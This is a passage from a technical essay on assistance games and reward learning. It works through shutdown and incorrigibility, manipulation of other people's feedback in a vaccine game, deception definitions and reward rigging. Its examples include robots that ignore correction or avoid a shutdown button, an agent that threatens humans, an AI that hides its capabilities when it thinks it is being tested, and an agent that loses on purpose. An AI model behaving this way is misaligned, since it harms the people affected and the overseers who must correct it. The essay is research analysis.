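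Assuming that people are alike is much like leaving out a feature, the one that distinguishes the principal from other people. Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the reward it would infer from each order alone would lead it to carry out that order. The inferred reward should nearly always do so, and if it often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

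The test relies on maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. An agent with a strong prior taken from other people could fail the test even if it had all the right features, so the test would need adapting.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a case in which nothing the human says changes the robot's choice. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to her and the other is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. Both possible values, 2 and 54, are greater than 1, so the robot takes the first action whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where θ is also 1, she loses 50. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, her average reward would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

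A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, she can order the second action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. Even then, the robot may find a way to avoid the button. Carey says that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

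*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* objects to two other assumptions of the assistance game: that the human knows her own reward, and that she pursues it with at most a standard kind of noise. If the agent can change which reward she pursues, it will in practice pick the one it expects to be easier to satisfy.

None of this is evidence about differences between people, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list a second human among the complications they leave for later. The results should still apply when people differ, because an agent's actions depend on its beliefs about θ, not on where those beliefs came from.

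In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, a false belief that people are alike can leave the human unable to correct the robot. If the robot doesn't expect her to teach, she can't correct it once it assigns more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape. Suppose it starts from even odds between two shapes, assumes a 90% chance that any two people want the same one, and then learns that a stranger wants a different shape from hers. It now assigns her shape a 10% probability, and her most informative move can raise that to only 18%. A robot that expects a reliable teacher can still recover, unless a hard limit on how much people differ has ruled out her shape.

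A false belief that people are alike mostly hurts users who differ from the people the agent learned from, whereas a sign error can hurt any user. Typical users get fast and accurate help, so the average satisfaction score could be high even while the assistant overrides every unusual user.

### A broader prior, and what it costs

Making the agent less sure that people are alike restores deference in the heating example. With s = 1, the agent asks before turning up the heating and gives much more weight to its principal's adjustments. The simulations with extra features also support this.

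The price is slower help. If σ really is 0.1, she almost certainly wants the heating up, so the question wastes 0.05. If σ is 1 and the agent fails to ask, the expected loss is 0.099 − 0.05, or about 0.05 as well, so at even odds between these two values of σ, asking and not asking come out about level. But the waste from a needless question never exceeds 0.05, whereas at σ = 3 the loss from not asking rises to 0.28. In this example a designer should lean towards asking unless there is good evidence that people are alike. (Estimating σ from data avoids the guess, if there are enough people to learn from.)

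Carey argues that an agent would be safe in this way only if it were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. Even a broad prior will therefore leave some of them out in practice.

The largest working example is AssistanceZero, a Minecraft assistant by Laidlaw and colleagues. Its prior over goals comes from an existing dataset of human-made houses, and a neural network learns to predict which block belongs where. The assistant reduced the number of building actions a simulated human needed from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

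The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same dataset as the training houses. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on unfamiliar houses, but gives little indication of how the assistant would act for someone who wants a bridge. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest building language-model assistants the same way, using a large set of written task descriptions instead of houses. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions. The arithmetic above implies that it would ask about differences that occur in the set and would have little reason to ask about any others.

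An assistant that finds out how well it did can manage without a good prior. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant sees the reward after each round. But it learns only about the action it took, so it has to find out what the person dislikes partly by taking actions that person dislikes. In many settings, an assistant would never see a reliable reward.

### Assistance without a reward model

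Some researchers drop reward inference and have the assistant maximise the person's empowerment, the mutual information between her actions and future states, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. Suppose she is in a corridor with two doors and is equally likely to try either. If both open, her choice determines which room she ends up in, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If a box blocks one door, so that she ends up in the same room whichever she tries, her empowerment is 0. An assistant can move the box without knowing which room she wants.

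*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants this way in a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the method scored 91 on average, against 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted randomly. It also led in the other two kitchens by smaller margins. The humans were simulated, and a reward-inferring assistant that does worse than random is a weak baseline, so this is weak evidence that empowerment beats reward learning done well.

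The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward a person can expect:

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β is again her reliability and e ≈ 2.72. The average runs over a distribution of reward functions, which the paper says one can read as a population of people with different objectives. The proof assumes that these rewards are spread uniformly over all the possibilities. So an assumption about how people differ comes back in, this time that their wants are as varied as they could be. Real tastes cluster, and in any case an average over a population promises nothing to a particular person.

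Empowerment can also conflict with what someone wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected their options would discourage them from having the child. Such an assistant would also be much less useful. In the heating example, it would keep the thermostat responsive to her but have no reason to warm the house before she came home.

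An assistant that helps one person may reduce another person's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small simulated worlds full of movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The user and the bystander have different goals, but the assistant never learns one person's goals from the other's behaviour, so a belief that people are alike plays no part in this result.

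The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. This suggests that a better objective could prevent some of the damage. However, the simulated bystanders followed fixed policies, and real people might resist or move elsewhere.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective meant to combine power fairly across everyone affected and over time. The assistant doesn't need to know anyone's goals, but it needs a model of how people would behave given each goal they might have. If that model assumes that everyone pursues a given goal in the same way, the assistant can misjudge how much control a person has, even if it has no belief about what she wants.

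## Checking whether an assistant gains by manipulating people

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games with a single human, whose reward the assistant shares, could remove incentives for deception that exist in today's training from human feedback. Even such an assistant would sometimes interfere with what its human observes, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines when. Adding a second human changes the assistant's incentives more, because the assistant doesn't share his reward. If he has his own assistant, whoever controls what he says also controls what that assistant learns to do.

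### Two teams making vaccines

Ward and colleagues introduce the problem with a hypothetical pandemic. There are two teams, M (for manipulator) and T (for target), each made up of a human and an agent with the same reward:

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂.

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of type-one and type-two vaccines. Each team has its own θ between 0 and 1, which only its human knows. The humans say which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each, the same batch sizes as in the office-supplies example.

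Agent M can also commit to destroying all the vaccines unless T's human does as it wants. His best response is to give in, so his agent gets no truthful feedback from him. (In the informal version by Ward and colleagues, agent M poisons him, and he gives no feedback at all.) The commitment must be binding because carrying out the threat would also deprive M's human of every vaccine she wanted. Otherwise, T's human could refuse and expect agent M to back down.

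*Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) gives two graphical conditions for an incentive to manipulate. One path must run from agent M's decision through T's human and T's agent to M's reward, so that agent M can gain from what T's human says. Another must run from agent M's decision to T's reward, so that agent M can affect how well off T's human is. The vaccine game has both paths, so whether agent M has this incentive depends on the payoffs.

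The shared value prior (SVP) leaves both paths in place but makes a threat less worthwhile, because agent M now loses evidence about its own principal by making one. Ward and colleagues' principle is that an agent will manipulate someone's action if it gains more from doing so than from seeing what that person would have done otherwise.

### Where the limit of 1/18 comes from

Suppose M's human says that she prefers type one. Ninety vaccines of type one are worth 90θ to her, and 50 of each type are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the 90 are better only if θ is above 5/9. Agent M knows only that θ is between 1/2 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 3/4, and the 90 are worth 67.5 on average. That is more than 50, so without more evidence agent M makes 90 of type one.

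If T's human honestly names type two, his θ is below 1/2. The θ of M's principal is above 1/2, and under the SVP the two values differ by less than ε, so hers must be less than 1/2 + ε. M therefore learns from his answer that she has only a slight preference between the types. With ε = 1/18, her θ is less than 5/9, so 50 of each are certainly better for her.

Ward and colleagues conclude that manipulation is sub-optimal for agent M when ε is at most 1/18. Their derivation shows that the person's statement is useful to agent M, but the conclusion also depends on how much agent M would gain by controlling the other team's batch. The paper doesn't give enough of the payoffs to calculate that gain.

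### What happens as people differ more

The sums from here on are not in the paper. They add these assumptions to the game:

- each agent makes one batch, and every vaccine counts for both teams;
- the θ of M's human is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the θ of T's human is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of hers;
- threats are free and always work, and they make T's human name the type that M's human prefers, so that his agent makes 90 of it.

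Steering matters only when the two humans would have named different types. Suppose M's human prefers type one, with θ = 1/2 + x. The other human's θ is then 1/2 − y, where x and y are positive and x + y < ε. All such pairs (x, y) are equally likely, so the average of x is ε/3.

If agent M steers him, both batches consist of 90 vaccines of type one, and M's human gets 180(1/2 + x), or 90 + 60ε on average. If agent M listens to him instead, it makes 50 of each. Suppose that agent T doesn't hold the SVP and makes 90 of type two. M's human then gets 50 + 90(1/2 − x), which averages 95 − 30ε. Observing beats steering by

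(95 − 30ε) − (90 + 60ε) = 5 − 90ε,

which is positive as long as ε is below 1/18. The paper's limit reappears, though from a different calculation.

If agent T holds the SVP too, it also makes 50 of each, and both humans get 100. The advantage of observing is then 100 − (90 + 60ε) = 10 − 60ε, which is positive when ε is below 1/6.

| ε | How often the humans disagree | Observing minus steering, if only agent M compromises | Observing minus steering, if both compromise |
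|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 2.5% | +0.5 | +7 |
| 1/10 | 5% | −4 | +4 |
| 1/6 | 8.3% | −10 | 0 |

The incentive to steer returns as people differ more, once ε passes 1/6. At that point the two humans still name the same type about 92% of the time. Above it, disagreement is no longer strong enough evidence that M's human is close to indifferent, so neither agent compromises. Each human gets 90 when they disagree, and steering gains agent M 60ε on average, which is at least 10.

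An assistant gains more by manipulating people whose own assistants control more, so the threshold also depends on how much the other team produces. Learning from what T's human says improves agent M's own batch by 5 − 30ε on average, and steering him improves T's batch by 60ε from the point of view of M's human. If agent T made ten batches and agent M still made one, the gain from steering would be ten times as large, while the value of the information would stay the same. With only agent M compromising, observing would then be better than steering only for ε below 1/126.

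### When the assumption is false

Suppose now that M's human has θ = 0.9 and T's human has θ = 0.1. They want nearly opposite things.

| What happens | M's human gets | T's human gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent makes 90 of its own human's type | 90 | 90 |
| Both agents make 50 of each | 100 | 100 |
| Agent M makes 50 of each, agent T makes 90 of type two | 59 | 131 |
| Agent M steers T's human, and both make 90 of type one | 162 | 18 |

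An agent M that knew both values would steer and gain 72 compared with the first row. This is manipulation under Ward's definition because T's human loses 72.

A hard SVP, which no evidence can overturn, keeps agent M from seeing this opportunity even when the SVP is false. When T's human names type two, agent M concludes that both humans are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each. If agent T reasons the same way, each human gets 100, which is better than the 90 they would get from two agents that know the truth and use no threats.

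The benefit depends on both agents making the same mistake. The first three rows are a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, M's human gets more if her own agent refuses to compromise (131 instead of 100, or 90 instead of 59). Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the SVP, since it lets an agent learn more about its own reward. The informal version adds the necessary condition that the assumption is correct, so a designer whose customers are unlike other people has a selfish reason to drop it.

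A common supplier might get both agents to compromise without any false belief. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models several AI providers, each giving instructions to many clients who meet in a game. In a single round, the providers' instructions change the equilibria only if some provider may guide more than one role in the same interaction. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can then become an equilibrium. Similarly, one company that supplied both vaccine agents could tell both to make 50 of each. If the providers meet repeatedly, long-run incentives can sustain any outcome that gives each provider at least what it can guarantee itself. Without threats, 100 each is such an outcome.

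The third row shows the result if only agent M has the false belief. Agent M expects agent T to share its assumption and compromise, so it expects to get 100 for its human but gets her 59. This result isn't an equilibrium of the real game, where agent M would do better by making 90 of type one. It also isn't an equilibrium of the game agent M believes it is playing, in which agent T would compromise. Standard multi-agent influence diagrams can't represent this situation, because they require all players to share correct beliefs about the game and about each other.

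Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend the diagrams to players with inconsistent beliefs and no common prior. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its capabilities, but the system believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It hides what it can do, and the human sees the dishonesty and never deploys it. This outcome, too, is not an equilibrium in either player's version of the game. Foxabbott and colleagues argue that the usual equilibrium concepts lead to strange recommendations in such cases. They propose starting from the deepest level of what each player believes about the others and working out best responses one level at a time from there. In the vaccine game, the method starts with the agent T that agent M imagines, which compromises. Agent M's best response is to compromise,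 and the real agent T, if it understands this, makes 90 of type two.

### A prior that evidence can change

A designer might prefer an SVP that the agent can unlearn. Suppose both agents think that people are either alike, with ε = 1/20, or unrelated, with each θ drawn separately. Two people name different types 2.5% of the time if people are alike and 50% of the time if they are unrelated, so each disagreement divides the odds that people are alike by 20. An agent that starts out 95% sure that people are alike is 49% sure after one disagreement and less than 5% sure after a second one on a separate question.

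This weakens the restraint even before any disagreement has occurred. A threat makes a difference only if T's human would otherwise name the other type. When agent M weighs up a threat, it therefore has to ask what would be true in that case, and in that case it would be only 49% sure that people are alike. Compromise is worthwhile only if x averages less than 1/18. With r for the belief in likeness after a disagreement, the condition is

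r/60 + (1 − r)/4 < 1/18,

since x averages 1/60 among alike people who disagree and 1/4 among unrelated ones. This requires r to be above 5/6, and an agent gets there only if it starts out more than 99% sure. At 95%, neither agent compromises, and agent M expects a gain of about 24 from steering whenever the humans disagree.

Designers therefore face a trade-off. An agent that gives weight to evidence that people's reward functions differ serves an unusual principal better, for the reasons discussed with the heating assistant, but it also regains an incentive to threaten other people. A hard SVP removes that incentive, but the agent then compromises when acting for a woman who values one type nine times as highly as the other.

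### Once the agent knows what its principal wants

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on the informal version. He argued that an agent eventually learns all it can about its reward. It then has nothing more to learn from the actions of T's human, and it starts to manipulate him. Shah was already wary of building in assumptions that may be false, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a temporary benefit.

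Ward, who had listed the same weakness in the post, agreed with Shah's worry and suggested keeping the agent uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling humans as unsure of their own rewards, or preferences as changing over time or with context. Ward was no longer sure about endorsing the SVP, but still thought it was the right type of solution, an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation. A more robust assumption had proved hard to find, because agents that share a world with many others seem bound to have incentives to manipulate each other.

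Shah's objection applies fully where people differ, and matters less the more alike they really are. Suppose agent M knows that its human's θ is 0.9. If everyone really is within 1/18 of everyone else, T's human has a θ above 0.84 and will name type one unprompted, so agent M gains nothing by threatening him. Agent M can gain only if its own human is close to indifferent, and even if it could dictate what T's human says, or silence him, it would then gain at most 5 on average. If people are unrelated, T's human names type two half the time, and steering him gains agent M 72 each time, or 36 on average. Similarity thus protects T's human both by making his honest answer informative, which is temporary, and by making the two humans rarely want different things, which lasts as long as people remain similar.

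A false hard SVP doesn't reliably get around this. Agent M would go on expecting T's human to agree, but once M knows that θ is 0.9, its model gives zero probability to him naming type two. If he does name it, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what M should believe next, so we can't count on M to stay harmless.

Ward's suggestion about changing preferences has its own risk, because an agent may be able to cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses Bob, who strongly dislikes conspiracy theorists. He might well prefer not to see conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist himself, and perhaps especially then. An agent that counted only Bob's later ratings could gain by making him a conspiracy theorist.

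### Threats that inform, and questions that never stop

Some manipulative actions are also informative, which Ward and colleagues list as another drawback of the SVP. The threat in their game is too severe to be informative. If T's human values type one at 0.1, he gets 18 by giving in and nothing if agent M destroys everything. Anyone would give in, so agent M learns nothing when he does.

Agent M would learn something from a milder threat, such as destroying a third of T's batch. If he refuses, he gets 60(1 − θ) from what remains of that batch and 90θ from agent M's, a total of 60 + 30θ. If he gives in, he gets 180θ, so he gives in only when θ is above 0.4. Agent M gets the batch it wants from people who are nearly indifferent, and learns from a refusal that someone has a firm preference. An agent that believes people are alike values this information more, so the SVP can make such a threat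 more attractive.

The SVP could also turn T's human into what Ward and colleagues call an "information pump", someone the agent questions to extract as much information as it can. At ε = 1/18, agent M gains about 0.09 vaccines per game on average from hearing him name a type, including the cases where it learns nothing useful. It would gain about 0.28 from knowing its principal's θ exactly. These gains are small, but agent M loses nothing by asking questions in this model, so it has a reason to keep asking until it knows his θ as exactly as he does. If the questioning leaves him worse off, it also counts as manipulation under Ward and colleagues' definition.

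An optimal agent could get all of these gains, but a trained one may never discover them. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested language models in six multi-agent environments and found that a model's tendency to manipulate varied with the task. In some tasks, the incentives in the prompt mattered most, but only if they introduced a new reward structure instead of restating the objective in words. In others, task difficulty mattered most. Finding no manipulation in one task is therefore weak evidence that there will be none in another. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) also reports that training on user feedback can produce manipulation aimed at a very small fraction of users.

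### What manipulation does to the evidence

Manipulation also spoils the data that everyone else learns from. Ward and colleagues state this as a theorem about a target T with reward function R_T. Suppose that:

1. the manipulator can make the target follow any policy, so that an observer sees m(T) instead of the policy the target would have chosen;
2. the manipulator doesn't care which targets end up with which policies, so that m(T) stays the same when T changes.

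An observer can then learn nothing about what the target wants (R_T) from the target's behaviour, because the observer sees only m(T), which doesn't change when R_T does.

The vaccine game meets both conditions with respect to naming a type. Agent M makes every target name type one, so agent T learns nothing about its human from hearing "type one".

Ward and colleagues remark that an observer loses information even without manipulation, if the observer doesn't know whether it has taken place. They are right that this uncertainty makes a person's choice less informative, but the observer still learns something if the person may be choosing freely. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on which of two types a person prefers, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is forcing the person to name type one. If the person names type one, the probability that they really prefer it rises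 to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. With a 90% chance of a threat, it rises only to 53%.

A corollary covers manipulators who do care which target does what. If some people are easier to push into a given policy than others, and the observer knows how the manipulator chooses, then the observer can again learn about the target from the observed behaviour. I think an observer would rarely know that much about a manipulator, except in a simulation.

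Even honest, unforced behaviour isn't enough to establish what someone wants. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* points out that many combinations of preferences and ways of making decisions produce the same behaviour, so an observer needs strong prior assumptions about one or the other. People may also mislead their own agents for strategic reasons, as *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) discusses. Manipulation by a third party adds to both problems.

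Later work gives a name to what happens to agent T. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception by its effect on behaviour, without referring to anyone's beliefs. Roughly, one player has an incentive to deceive another about a fact if two conditions hold:

- it has an incentive to influence the other's decision, which would disappear if the other could observe the fact directly;
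- the other would have decided differently after observing the fact.

By this definition, agent M openly threatens T's human while deceiving that human's agent about the human's θ. Agent M doesn't need to know θ to do this, and one of the paper's examples is a system that denies a human information the system doesn't have either. The paper also proves that nobody can have an incentive to deceive a player about something that player already observes. A feedback channel that agent M can't reach would therefore remove this incentive, as long as agent M can threaten only the human. In *Honesty is the best policy*, Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues later gave a definition of deception grounded in philosophy and ran experiments with language models. The SVP still seems to be a proposal with one worked example, the vaccine game.

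### When an agent influences its own reward

Agent M interferes with what another agent learns. An agent can also interfere with its own learning, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out conditions under which it can't. The paper's main example also depends on whether two people agree. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker is easier and yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1.

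A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In symbols,

Σ P(h | π) E[R | h], summing over every complete history h,

has to be the same for every policy π, where E[R | h] is the average of the reward functions that the agent might hold after h. (The same must be true from any point partway through.) A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter, so that asking merely reveals them. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

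| What the child knows about the parents | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the first case, asking either parent reveals the same fact. In the second, the child hears "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks, so it can't change the odds, but its choice of parent does determine its career if the parents happen to differ. In the third, the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. Disagreement makes the process riggable only if the child can predict who will say what. Even a slight difference in the odds is enough. If the mother says banker 60% of the time and the father 50%, asking her is worth 6.4 on average and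 asking him 5.5.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess as white or black, depending on a coin flip, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The two functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

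If the learning process is riggable, an agent may choose an action that loses reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whether it learns the banker or the doctor reward function. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, while asking the father would leave it with a reward function that yields only 1.

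Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the example, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared the ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" one, which adopts the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. The default policy here was to go straight to the mother, and they treated her answer as correct.

- When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the ordinary agent walked over to her to collect the answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. The counterfactual agent went straight for the money and scored 9.9.
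- When both were certain to say doctor, the ordinary agent avoided asking and went for the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but its true score was −0.1, against 0.9 for the counterfactual agent.
- When the answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer. It valued this at 5.2, but its true score was 2.45, against 5.0.
- When the parents always agreed and either answer was equally likely, both agents scored 5.2.

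In the second experiment, the two parents agreed completely, but the agent still rigged its learning by asking neither of them. When people have similar reward functions, an agent doesn't gain by choosing whom to ask, but it may still gain by asking nobody.

The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but when people differ, the designers have to decide in advance whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to make many decisions beforehand.

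In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong and Shah debated whether assistance games already avoid rigging. Shah claimed that an optimal agent in an assistance game can't rig its learning relative to the game's prior, because the true reward is fixed and the agent can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Armstrong answered that some processes only look like this. An agent might start with even odds on whether a programmer wants cake or death and update on what the programmer says, but if it can influence what the programmer says, the process is riggable. They came close to agreeing. Shah had meant only rigging under a fixed prior, and he accepted that a bad prior or a bad rule for updating it can still lead to bad behaviour.

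Neither condition protects T's human. Agent M may learn about its own principal in an uninfluenceable way and still gain 72 by threatening T's human, because the threat changes what agent T learns without changing M's own reward function. The designers of agent T could apply the counterfactual method to its learning, so that it serves the preference its human would have stated if agent M had not been there. Threatening him would then be pointless, provided that agent T can work out what he would have said. But agent M could threaten agent T directly. If agent T knows its human's θ is 0.1, it gets him 18 by making type one and nothing if agent M destroys all the vaccines, so it would give in for the same reason he did.

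## Checking whether people gain by misleading the learner

People can also give false answers without being threatened. A system that serves several people has to compromise between them, and each person may be able to shift the compromise in their favor by misstating what they want.

In an assistance game with one human, the human has nothing to gain by misleading the agent, because the two share a reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which one robot acts for N people. The robot's reward combines theirs, for example by adding them up, while each person still receives only their own. The game is no longer fully cooperative, because what is best for the group may not be best for a particular member.

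Suppose the office-supplies agent now works for two people who share everything it makes. Her θ is 0.7 and his is 0.4, and each reports a number to the agent. To maximise the total, the agent makes 90 paperclips if the average report is above 5/9, 90 staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each otherwise. Honest reports average 0.55, so the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50 to each person. If she claims her θ is 1, the average rises to 0.7 and the agent makes 90 paperclips, worth 63 to her and 36 to him. If he anticipates this and claims 0, the average is 0.5 and the agent makes 50 of each again. Either person would now do worse by switching to an honest report. If she returned to 0.7 while he still claimed 0, for example, the agent would make 90 staples, worth 27 to her.

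### Lying to a pooled learner

People can also gain by misleading a pooled learner that ranks options by Borda count. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Everyone compares every pair once, without noise, and the agent picks the option with the most wins.

| What people report | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
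| The three report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| The three report A, C, B and the two report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 |

If everyone answers honestly, B wins. The three can make A win if each changes one answer and claims to prefer C to B. That answer doesn't involve A, but each win B loses improves A's standing relative to B.

The lie can do a lot of harm for a small gain. Suppose the three people value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the two value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. If A is chosen instead of B, the three gain 0.1 each and the two lose 1 each, so the total falls from 4.7 to 3. The two can retaliate by claiming to like C best, as in the last row. C then wins and the total falls to 1, although C is nobody's real favorite.

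Whether people gain by lying also depends on what the system does with the fitted rewards. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a model that chooses randomly between two options, using the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. They show that this model serves people exactly as well as a rule that picks a random annotator for each question and copies that annotator's answer, assuming the mix of questions is the same in use as in training.

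Under such a rule, the lie in the table leaves the three worse off, because it moves wins from B to C, which they like less, without giving A any more. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that pooled learning is *strategyproof* in this case, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. But the result requires noise-free answers, because someone who would honestly choose A 73% of the time can get A more often by choosing it every time. The lie in the table also works again if the system is trained to maximise the fitted reward instead of sampling from it.

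### Gibbard's theorems

A different voting rule can reduce the incentive to lie in some cases. An and Du suggest using rules that always elect an option that beats every other one head to head, which they consider less open to manipulation than Borda. In the table's example, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so such a rule would choose A if everyone answered honestly. The three voters who prefer A would have no reason to lie, and the other two couldn't change the result by lying.

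No rule works for every set of preferences, however, unless it is too crude to be much use. Fickinger and colleagues adapt two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, from 1973 and 1978. They call a mechanism straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does afterwards, the only straightforward mechanisms without randomness are of two kinds:

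- one person decides among the possible outcomes;
- the robot considers only two possible outcomes, whatever people show it.

If the robot may randomise, it can also choose at random between mechanisms of roughly these kinds. For example, it could pick a person at random and do what that person wants.

The theorems show that if people may have any preferences at all, some combination of preferences will give someone a reason to take the others' behaviour into account. They don't show that people will lie, or even that most people could gain by lying. Designers can avoid creating this incentive by restricting the preferences they allow for, or by making people worse off if they are dishonest.

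### Misleading a robot by demonstration

Demonstrations can mislead a learner too. Fickinger and colleagues run maximum-entropy IRL on a pair of paths, one from each of two people, and have the robot optimise the resulting reward. This kind of IRL depends only on the average features of the demonstrations, so a person who knows what the other will show can choose a path that brings the average to where she wants it.

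Suppose the only feature is the number of steps spent in the sun. She wants the robot to spend 10, and the other person's path has none. If she demonstrates 10, the average is only 5, so she has to demonstrate 20 to bring it to 10. With N people, she should aim for N times her own ideal, minus the sum of everyone else's features, or as close to that as a possible path allows.

They tested this in a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. The strategic person's feature weights were 0.9, 1 and 0, and the attack also accounted for the reward she got from her own path. Her best response was the honest path when the other person's weights were 1, 0 and 0. But when the other person's weights were 0, 0 and 1, so the two cared about entirely different features, her best response was a different path, chosen to shift the robot's inference.

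This agrees with the office-supplies example, where one person exaggerates because the other wants something else. If people's reward functions are similar, the honest compromise is already close to what each of them wants. But the grid experiment covers only two pairings in one small world, so it illustrates the point more than it establishes it.

Finding a profitable lie can be practical. A second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that a person can compute the best misleading path in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. In the paper's grid world, the computation took very little time. The person must still know the other people's demonstrations, which ordinary users rarely do.

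### Honest favourites are not enough

Several people are harder to serve than one, even if they all tell the truth. Fickinger and colleagues show this in a bandit problem, where each round is a choice from a fixed set of options. The robot can choose or let a person choose, but it sees only which option the person chose, not how much the person liked it. Fickinger and colleagues measure regret, which is the average reward per person lost by not choosing the best option for the group, added up over all rounds.

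If the robot serves one person who always chooses her favourite, it can copy her and has no regret. With several people, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest average value, 0.4, but neither person chooses it. A robot that settles on either person's favourite gets an average of 0.3, so its regret grows by 0.1 per round and reaches 100 after 1,000 rounds. Watching them for longer doesn't help, because they keep making the same two choices.

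### Demonstrations that cost the liar something

Demonstrations given during real work can affect the person who gives them. Someone who misleads a robot by steering it to a bad option has to put up with that option in the meantime. If this harms them more than the deception could benefit them, they do better by demonstrating honestly.

Fickinger and colleagues turn this into a bound on the exploration time. Each person makes T choices and receives the reward from each, and the robot then acts once. Let R* be the value of a person's favourite option and Δ the gap between it and the next best. A person who chooses the favourite less than a fraction γ of the time gives up more than (1 − γ)TΔ. The robot's single action can't repay more than R*, so such a strategy is always worse than honesty if

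T > R* / ((1 − γ)Δ).

For someone who values the best option at 0.5 and the next at 0.4, more than 50 rounds are enough to rule out any strategy that is honest less than 90% of the time. Fewer rounds are needed if the robot counts only the option that each person chose most often. To mislead the robot, the person would then have to choose something other than their favorite at least half the time, and with more than 10 rounds they would not gain by doing so.

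The second paper gives a similar condition based on how much people care about their own demonstrations. In the simplest case, a demonstration is a single choice with a whole-number reward from 0 to M. If a person gives the demonstration more than M times as much weight as the robot's later action, every mechanism becomes straightforward. Misleading the robot can gain the person at most M, and a misleading demonstration loses them more than that.

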